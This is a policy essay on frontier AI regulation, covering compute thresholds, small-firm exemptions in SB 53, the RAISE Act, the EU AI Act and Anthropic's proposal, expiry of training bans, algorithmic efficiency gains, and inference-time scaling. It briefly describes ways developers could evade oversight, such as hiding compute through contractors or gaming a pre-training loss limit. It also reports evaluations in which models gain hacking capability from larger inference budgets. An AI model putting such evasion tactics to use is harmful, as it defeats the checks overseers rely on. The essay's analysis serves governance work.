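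Waiting periods have a similar weakness. If Anthropic released a model on the day it finished training, a researcher at OpenAI could use it for capabilities research before Anthropic's own researchers could. This hardly matters if the wait is 14 days, since the company may still be testing the model, but it would matter if the wait were nine months. Each lab would have to use its own old models for research but could subscribe to its rivals' new ones. Elifland and romeo therefore distinguish a lag on internal use from a "uniform" lag, which would also bar outside customers from using a new model for AI research.

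A uniform lag is more consistent, but it requires the seller to judge what its customers are doing. An AI agent fixing a data pipeline may do the same work at a hospital as at an AI lab. Some customers also have contracts under which the provider keeps no transcripts, so an auditor couldn't check later. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs does, because the requests come from ordinary users.

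The better remedy is to track how much computing leading AI developers buy. A seller knows which accounts belong to these developers and how much they use, even if it keeps no transcripts. It could report those totals to the auditor, who would count them as capabilities research unless the buyer showed that the work was something else. The two labs in the example would then each be at 55%, which breaches the cap. Customers who don't develop leading models would notice nothing. A lab could still conceal its purchases by using a contractor or a new company, so auditors would have to trace large accounts to their real owners, much as banks do.

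## Exemptions for small firms

A small-firm exemption frees small developers from a rule that would otherwise apply to their models. A compute threshold already spares most small companies, since few can pay for a very large run. Caputo (2025) considers this an advantage of regulating by pre-training scale, because the burden falls on the big companies best able to bear it. A separate exemption matters only to a small company that crosses the threshold anyway. Lawmakers want to spare such companies because testing and paperwork cost about the same whatever a firm's size, and because start-ups may one day compete with the largest developers.

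### What each test measures

Annual revenue shows how easily a company can pay for lawyers and safety testers and, roughly, how many people use its products. It is hard to fake because auditors already check it, but it is almost useless for predicting what the company's next model will be able to do.

Revenue figures can also be badly out of date. Evans (2026) notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the last 28 days multiplied by 13) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion around the middle of 2026. A company that had $400 million of revenue in 2026 and then grew this fast would be earning about $2 billion a year by mid-2027. If companies counted as large only when their revenue in the previous calendar year was above $500 million, this one wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

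The cost of a training run is a proxy for the developer's wealth and, more roughly, for the model's capability. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, points out that the cost test effectively raises the compute threshold as chips get cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and it buys more each year. That helps start-ups, but a dangerous model remains just as dangerous when it becomes cheaper to train.

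A cost test also depends on which costs the developer has to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that counting only the final run, and leaving out discarded branches, would let developers omit much of the project. It proposes counting all project spending except spending on open resources that already existed and on work done only to reduce risks to society.

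Research spending shows whether a company is trying to reach the frontier, even if it has nothing to sell yet. It is harder to check than revenue because a company can dispute which salaries and experiments count as AI research.

American workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs, because businesses that small may not have enough staff to fill in the forms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, advises against such headcount tests for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry might only be trying out AI. The report recommends choosing a test that fits the rule's purpose, such as revenue or headcount for protecting start-ups and capability tests for preventing misuse.

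### Current rules and Anthropic's proposal

California's SB 53 combines a compute test with a revenue test. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

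Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model it releases, covering basics such as the model's languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and it may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally.

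The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A small developer that concealed an incident would be breaking the law but wouldn't face that fine. The legislature found that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions.

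New York first used a test based on spending. Under the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a developer was large if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to JD Supra. Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

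Because the test changed between the December and March versions, a laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and sold nothing would no longer count as large.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It doesn't cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and makes large developers share the cost of running the office that supervises them.

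In the EU, a company's size affects its paperwork more than its safety duties. A ten-person company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has safety duties, just as Google does.

The July 2026 amendments extended some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms to slightly larger "small mid-caps". Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They can now use simplified technical documentation, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This mainly helps makers of high-risk systems such as hiring software. ACT, a trade association, says in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that its members had found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies.

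Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for US federal law in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and bring in an independent evaluator. Anthropic also sets out ways for a government agency to block unsafe models.

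A developer that met neither financial test would have no duties under the framework, however large its training run. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria every year. It also accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary if dangerous models can be trained with less compute.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and make the company itself the main object of regulation. As an illustrative threshold, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would answer for all its risky activities, including those that don't involve a particular model.

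Their strongest argument is that many dangers come from how a company operates. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it. A rule based on examining each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

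Regulating companies rather than models also avoids the need to define a "new model" that must be reported, which is hard when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to financial regulation, where products change quickly and a bank's poor management can make a safe product risky overnight. The leading companies change less often than their models do, so lawmakers would also have to update the test for which companies are covered less often.

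A developer could try to avoid the test by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be fairly obvious.

The more serious objection is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon can do so whether its developer earns $5 million or $5 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and that they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate those companies. They would still want special supervision of the leading companies, whose models may pose new kinds of risk.

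I find that persuasive for rules meant to gather information, because the leaders are where new dangers are most likely to appear first.

An exemption for small firms works less well for a rule meant to stop a dangerous model from existing, since a single company below the spending threshold could build that model.

### Three hard cases

A laboratory with rich investors and no products could spend $2 billion a year on research and train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $210 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish the short report either. The original RAISE Act would have treated it as large. Anthropic's framework would cover it because of its research spending, but would no longer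 apply if the laboratory cut that spending to $900 million.

A state-backed laboratory is harder to classify. New York's amending bill limits "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, which seems to exclude a laboratory inside a ministry but not necessarily a state-owned company. Government funding isn't revenue in the ordinary sense, so even a covered laboratory might not count as large unless a court treated other state-owned companies as its affiliates. A spending test could also miss the laboratory if the government gave it free time on a national computing cluster.

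Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the AI Act (2026) shows that the EU's rules apply to providers that put models on its market, wherever they are based. A foreign government could therefore avoid the rules by keeping its model off the EU market. Only an agreement between states could reliably cover such a project, and it would have to count chips and FLOP, because a government can make its own project look small on paper.

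DeepSeek is the best-known example of a small firm that got frontier results cheaply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites it as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. Training its R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $3 million in rented computing at Heim and Koessler's prices. That is below the compute thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's law and Anthropic's framework, so removing their financial tests would not make those thresholds cover R1. The European Commission could still designate such a model because of its capabilities.

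DeepSeek also shows how quickly a firm can stop being small. It raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of over $50 billion, according to Cravath (2026). None of these rules has a test for money raised or valuation.

| Rule | Rich laboratory without revenue | State laboratory with the same run | Small firm with a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Basic duties, no civil penalties | Probably basic duties at most | Not covered |
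| RAISE Act as amended | Basic duties, no civil penalties | Not covered if part of a government | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Safety duties if it supplies the EU market | Safety duties if it supplies the EU market | No safety duties unless the Commission designates the model |
| Anthropic's framework | All duties | All duties if it spends over $1 billion a year | Not covered |
| MIRI draft | Banned | Banned | Banned |

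### Why a ban can't have the same exemption

Exempting small firms from paperwork makes sense because the cost of complying could put a start-up out of business. If a start-up doesn't publish a safety framework, the public loses some information, but the start-up's model may well be harmless, and lawmakers can extend the duty later if it isn't.

A ban on dangerous training runs is different, because it is meant to ensure that nobody does one. Suppose a treaty banned runs above 10^26 FLOP but exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Such a run costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A large developer could also pay an independent start-up to do the run and then license the model. Counting affiliates' revenue toward the limit wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would be the start-up's customer rather than its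 affiliate.

A higher threshold would help only for a while. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $700 million at the same prices, but a little over $300 million after two years if prices kept falling at the recent rate. At the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24, where a run costs around $1 million, the exemption would cover almost every company in the world. The exemption would be harmless only if no small firm could do a banned run, in which case no small firm would need it.

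A treaty can still help small firms without changing which runs are legal. The MIRI draft requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The agency could review applications from universities and small companies first, or help these applicants prepare the forms. It could also charge its operating costs to the largest developers, as New York does.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Critics suspect the large AI developers of wanting rules that only they can afford to follow. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

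The obvious reply is that these rules exempt small rivals. Anthropic's framework would place no duties on a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending, but would apply in full to Anthropic. New York's change of test also helped laboratories with little revenue rather than large, established companies. The costs are hardly a barrier for the companies still covered. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eleven minutes at the mid-2026 rate that Evans gives.

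This answers the simplest version of the charge, but not the version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf believes that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. If the government requires the tests and audits that Anthropic already does, Anthropic has less to change than other large developers do. Exempting start-ups does not remove that advantage. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent without government enforcement, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

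Karpf is right that a company shouldn't get to design its own supervision, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can still be good. The June framework does include government enforcement, with penalties that rise with a company's global revenue. A fair test is whether Anthropic would also accept rules that burden it more than its rivals.

The exemption also hurts competition, because a growing company takes on many new duties at once when it crosses the line. The EU's relief for mid-caps is partly a response to this problem. The Council of the European Union (2026) describes companies that outgrow the small-business category as vital to the EU's economy. A gradual increase in duties would burden them less than a single threshold at $500 million.

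A training ban has to apply to small firms too, so its supporters can't defend it by saying that small rivals are exempt. The companies that already own the strongest models would keep them, and no start-up could legally train a better one. Supporters would have to argue that safety justifies this loss of competition.

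## Expiry dates and thresholds that change

Start-ups and rival governments might accept a training ban more readily if they knew it would end. Lawmakers can put four kinds of timing provisions in a rule, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 had a similar time limit. A review clause requires somebody to reconsider the rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force until lawmakers change it. California's SB 53, for example, requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions. An adjustment power lets an authority move the threshold without a new law or treaty. The European Commission has that power over its 10^25 threshold, and the MIRI draft agreement would let its parties change the thresholds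 after it takes effect.

A safety condition keeps the rule in force until somebody shows that ending it is safe. The MIRI draft agreement cites a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. MIRI's halt has a similar condition and could last decades. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests a milder version in which AI companies would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

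A rule without an expiry date can still be short-lived. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 had none, but a new president revoked it less than fifteen months later.

### A fixed threshold covers more runs each year

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed two fixed thresholds by the end of 2028.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
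|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

A relative threshold could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. In one forecast, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, and that number would hardly grow.

The contrast comes from how developers divide their computing among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, each tenfold band of model sizes received roughly ten times as much computing in total as the band below it, so each band contained about the same number of models. A relative threshold always covers one band, while a fixed threshold covers more bands as the largest runs grow. Kumar and Manning assumed that total AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year. If the largest run grows at that rate, a fixed threshold covers about 0.6 of a band more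 each year. With 15 models per band, it would catch about nine more new models each year than the year before.

The forecast for 10^26 FLOP may prove too high, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that some of these models had advanced the frontier and some had used much less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The comparison includes post-training compute, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kumar and Manning also assumed that 40% of AI computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, but OpenAI's final training runs probably took less than a quarter of its computing in 2025. Nobody can check the forecast properly, because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret.

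Fewer runs above the threshold would make the rule narrower but would not be a good sign for safety. Developers who can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP have less reason to exceed that amount, and the rule would then fail to cover the models it was meant for. McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has since proposed 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold would probably affect it more than most of them. That is some evidence against Karpf's charge that Amodei supports only rules that favour Anthropic.

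### The same compute buys more capability

MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If so, the time it takes for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today to need only 10^24 is

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

The price falls even faster because computing also gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. A hundredfold saving in compute brings that down to $700,000. If the amount of computing a dollar buys also keeps growing 49% a year, the run will cost about $130,000 after 4.2 years, which many university departments could afford.

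The threefold figure could be too high or too low. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

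But their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and many methods work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a technique saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Small experiments with public methods could therefore miss much of the efficiency that the leading companies have gained.

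In November 2026, OpenAI released the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. This doesn't translate directly into an efficiency gain, because OpenAI may also have used more compute for the later models. But compute has diminishing returns under scaling laws, so a steady increase in compute should make the loss fall more slowly over time.

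At least part of the break may be due to delayed progress at OpenAI. gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The loss data fit this account fairly well, since they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Spread over the whole period since late 2022, the recent improvement amounts to a fall in loss of about 0.05 a year, which is much less startling. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

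METR's findings about Anthropic are harder to explain as the result of a backlog. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

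METR measured overall progress on well-defined tasks, so its multiplier isn't a rate of algorithmic progress. Applying it to the threefold estimate still gives some idea of how much the answer could change:

| Assumption | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's small-scale result | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
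| The same, sped up 1.4 times | 4.7-fold | 3 years |
| The same, sped up 2 times | 9-fold | 2.1 years |

Even the slowest of these would make a threshold obsolete long before a decades-long halt ended. The fastest would do so in about the time MIRI allows for its agreement to take effect.

### Move the threshold or restrict research

An authority has to raise a threshold as training runs grow to keep it narrow, but lower it as methods improve to keep it safe. With runs growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, the ratio between the two targets grows 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants the threshold in American law lowered from 10^26 to 10^25.

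A relative threshold only helps with breadth. It suits the EU, which wants to identify the current leading models. It makes little sense under a ban, because if nobody may exceed the largest existing run, the relative threshold becomes a fixed one. If the authorities allowed larger runs, the threshold would rise with them, even as each FLOP produced more capability.

A ban meant to hold capability constant would instead have to lower its threshold over time. Suppose a treaty started at 10^24 FLOP and cut the threshold to a third of its previous level each year. After 4.2 years it would reach 10^22, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no oversight. After another 4.2 years it would reach 10^20, and a single H100 at half its peak speed could complete a run that size in less than three days. Inspectors would have lost any realistic chance of finding violations long before then.

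MIRI would rather stop the methods from improving. Its draft prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect violations. The monitors' rule against new algorithms wouldn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would check, so MIRI accepts the risk that illicit research could make runs of that size dangerous.

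MIRI describes these restrictions as narrowly targeted, but they would apply to people who never do large training runs. The largest runs by Patel, who is best known as a podcaster, and Han would cost about $10 each at MIRI's prices and are a thousand times too small to need the agency's approval. But developers can learn from the study where to look for more capability per FLOP, which is the sort of knowledge a research ban would have to suppress to work. It is debatable whether the draft's wording would cover such a study, and researchers who weren't sure might avoid the subject.

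If their result is right and better data have contributed about three times as much as better recipes, a list of permitted algorithms would restrict only the smaller contributor. Monitors would also need a list of permitted datasets, or some way to tell whether a developer had filtered an old dataset with a new technique. MIRI expects its agreement to limit improvements in data quality "to some extent", which may not be enough.

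The ban on large runs would by itself probably make algorithmic progress below the limit slower than it is today. If a method only helps at 10^25 FLOP, nobody could test it properly under a limit of 10^24, and it would be of little use to someone training a small model in secret. Davidson thinks scale makes only a small difference to whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. Scale might matter more under a treaty that banned the largest runs.

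A government could also allow the research and try to control the hardware more tightly. backslashN says Plan A, an international slowdown deal, takes this approach. Developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the theory that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be supervised. This avoids policing ideas, but it assumes that dangerous models will continue to need large clusters. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure makes that assumption look doubtful. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that newer methods could now produce an equally capable model with about 10^26. By these guesses, the run would still be large, but another three- or ninefold saving would change that conclusion.

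Pachocki's proposal to limit pre-training loss avoids much of the arithmetic. Loss already reflects better algorithms and data, so the limit wouldn't weaken whenever somebody found a more efficient pre-training method. But a company can manipulate its measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think post-training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on pre-training research as well. Changing the measure therefore reduces the need for research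 restrictions but doesn't remove it.

### Should a ban expire?

A research ban makes the case for an expiry date much stronger. Letting an international agency decide for decades which computer science people may do is a more serious restriction than asking a dozen companies to give up their largest training runs indefinitely, and governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency was over. With an expiry date, supporters of the ban have to return with evidence and win another vote, and a government that doubts the danger can sign without committing its successors. An expiry date also limits the damage if MIRI has set the threshold too low, as it admits it may have.

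An expiry date would also give weaker countries some bargaining power. A country without a frontier model could agree to a ten-year limit, then refuse to renew it unless the countries with exempt models had provided the access they promised. Under a permanent treaty, its only comparable threat would be to leave.

The problem is the software overhang, the unused progress that builds up while the limit is in force. Larsen and colleagues also expect one under a limit on loss. Suppose a ban lasts three years and doesn't restrict research, so methods become three times as efficient each year, and companies keep buying enough chips to support fivefold annual growth in the largest run. When the ban expires, they could use 5^3 = 125 times as much compute, with methods 3^3 = 27 times as efficient. This would be equivalent to a 3,375-fold jump in training compute, which developers would otherwise have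 made in several steps, with a chance to test the models at each one. Companies would probably buy somewhat fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although they could use them to serve customers until the ban expired.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. That seems right. Three years of safety research might be worth a burst of faster progress afterward, and governments could make that progress more gradual by raising the threshold in stages. But a fixed date doesn't ensure that the safety research will have succeeded by then. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very low, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If he's right, a two- or three-year limit would expire with the main problem unsolved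 and much better methods available to everybody.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. This preserved the treaty, but the states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament. Governments that are told today that an AI ban is only temporary will probably remember this precedent.

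New START, by contrast, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for ten years from February 2011, with the option of one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed on the extension in early 2021, days before the treaty would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. The limits lapsed when relations were far worse than at signing, which is also when limits on weapons are most useful. An AI treaty could easily lapse in the same way, since a government that thinks its rival is about to build superintelligence will be tempted to let the treaty expire and build its own.

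A safety condition avoids an arbitrary date, but somebody has to decide when developers have met it. Under the MIRI draft, the obvious judge is the Executive Council, where the United States or China could use its veto to prolong the ban if it was content with the exempt models it already had. If each company judges its own progress toward Pachocki's milestone, the limit could end too early, because the company that most wants to train a larger model would decide whether it was ready.

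Governments could also give different parts of the agreement different end dates. The case for an early end date is strongest for the restrictions on research, which are the most intrusive part and the easiest to abuse. They might come up for a vote every two or three years. The chip monitoring should last longest. If the ban lapsed but inspectors still knew where the large clusters were and what they were doing, governments could reimpose the ban within weeks. If the monitoring lapsed too, finding all those chips again might take years.

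## Whether inference-time scaling defeats a training limit

A training limit can also become less effective without any new algorithm or dataset, because most models do better with more computation on each task. Critics of training limits argue that extra inference can replace training compute efficiently enough to matter. Since narrow limits exempt inference, they say, somebody could run a model trained below the threshold with a great deal of inference and get the dangerous abilities the threshold was meant to prevent.

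Whether the objection succeeds depends on how well the replacement works and what it costs.

### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest method is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, corrects mistakes and tries other approaches before it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. Developers use reinforcement learning to make long reasoning productive, as OpenAI did with o1. In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same problem many times independently. The answer can then be chosen by a majority vote, by a second model that scores the attempts, or by a test such as running the code.

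How much extra attempts help depends heavily on how the final answer is chosen. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system once in every 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 attempts it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A majority vote over the same 5,000 attempts would almost certainly return a failure. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes the general point that more attempts keep helping if a checker can recognise a correct answer, but without such a checker they stop helping early and can even make the result worse.

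Search works on partial solutions, dropping the poor ones and extending the promising ones. Chess and Go programs have long done this. In a team of agents, copies of a model divide up a job, use tools and check each other's work. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that one such job can take hundreds of model calls, each with its own long reasoning.

### Early estimates of the exchange rate

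In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* compared five techniques and roughly estimated how much of one kind of compute can replace the other in different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
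| Answers that are cheap to check, with many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Epoch AI had seen the last rate only in programming problems and formal mathematics. It also ran programs that play the board game Hex. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong ones needed only about 13 times as much to make up for a fortyfold cut. The tradeoff disappeared as play became perfect.

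*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared a language model with one about 14 times larger on mathematics problems, giving both the same total compute. A model M times larger takes M times as much compute to train on the same data, and M times as much to produce each token. The smaller model can therefore multiply its inference by

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens that the larger model will generate in use, divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14 and light use (R = 0.16), the smaller model gets about 258 times the inference. With heavy use (R = 22), it gets only 16 times.

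The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions when use was light, while the larger one did better on the hardest questions, and usually when use was heavy. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reached a similar result with a simplified mathematical model, in which extra inference beats extra training only if the task is easy enough and something can score the answers well.

Someone planning a single attack would use a model lightly, which makes it more practical to substitute inference compute for training. But a dangerous task is likely to be hard for a model below the threshold, and early evidence suggested that more training works better than more inference on hard tasks.

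### Results with much larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Most of them work at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, let each model try each task several times, and summarised the older parts of long transcripts so that it could carry on. A model could also revise its answer, and in some runs it learned whether the answer was right. On five of the benchmarks, they compared the new budgets with the usual ones:

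| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

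The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether answers were correct and 8.3 points without it. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual budget for every model.

On a set of 71 hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by how long a task would take a human, using the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An earlier study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step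 Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get them.

These budgets are large for a test, but an attacker could easily afford them. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, 50 million tokens take about 10^19 FLOP. That much computing costs about $10 at MIRI's price for training, and might cost a few times more for inference.

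Extra inference clearly makes models more capable, at least where they can check their own work. It's less clear that it can replace training. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from larger inference budgets, while the two oldest models stopped improving earlier on FrontierMath. In the corporate attack, the oldest model levelled off at a low score, so a weak model may keep failing even with a very large inference budget.

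But a newer model didn't necessarily take more compute to train. The post-training that probably turned GPT-4o into o1 took relatively little compute, and much of what it added was the ability to use long reasoning. A developer could raise the level a weak model can reach in the same way, without a large run. A limit would have to cap post-training to stop this, as the MIRI draft agreement does.

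### Ord's analysis

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (first published by Forethought, 2025) distinguishes extra inference at deployment, which improves the answer to the task at hand, from extra inference during training, which produces material for training the next model.

For deployment, Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference.

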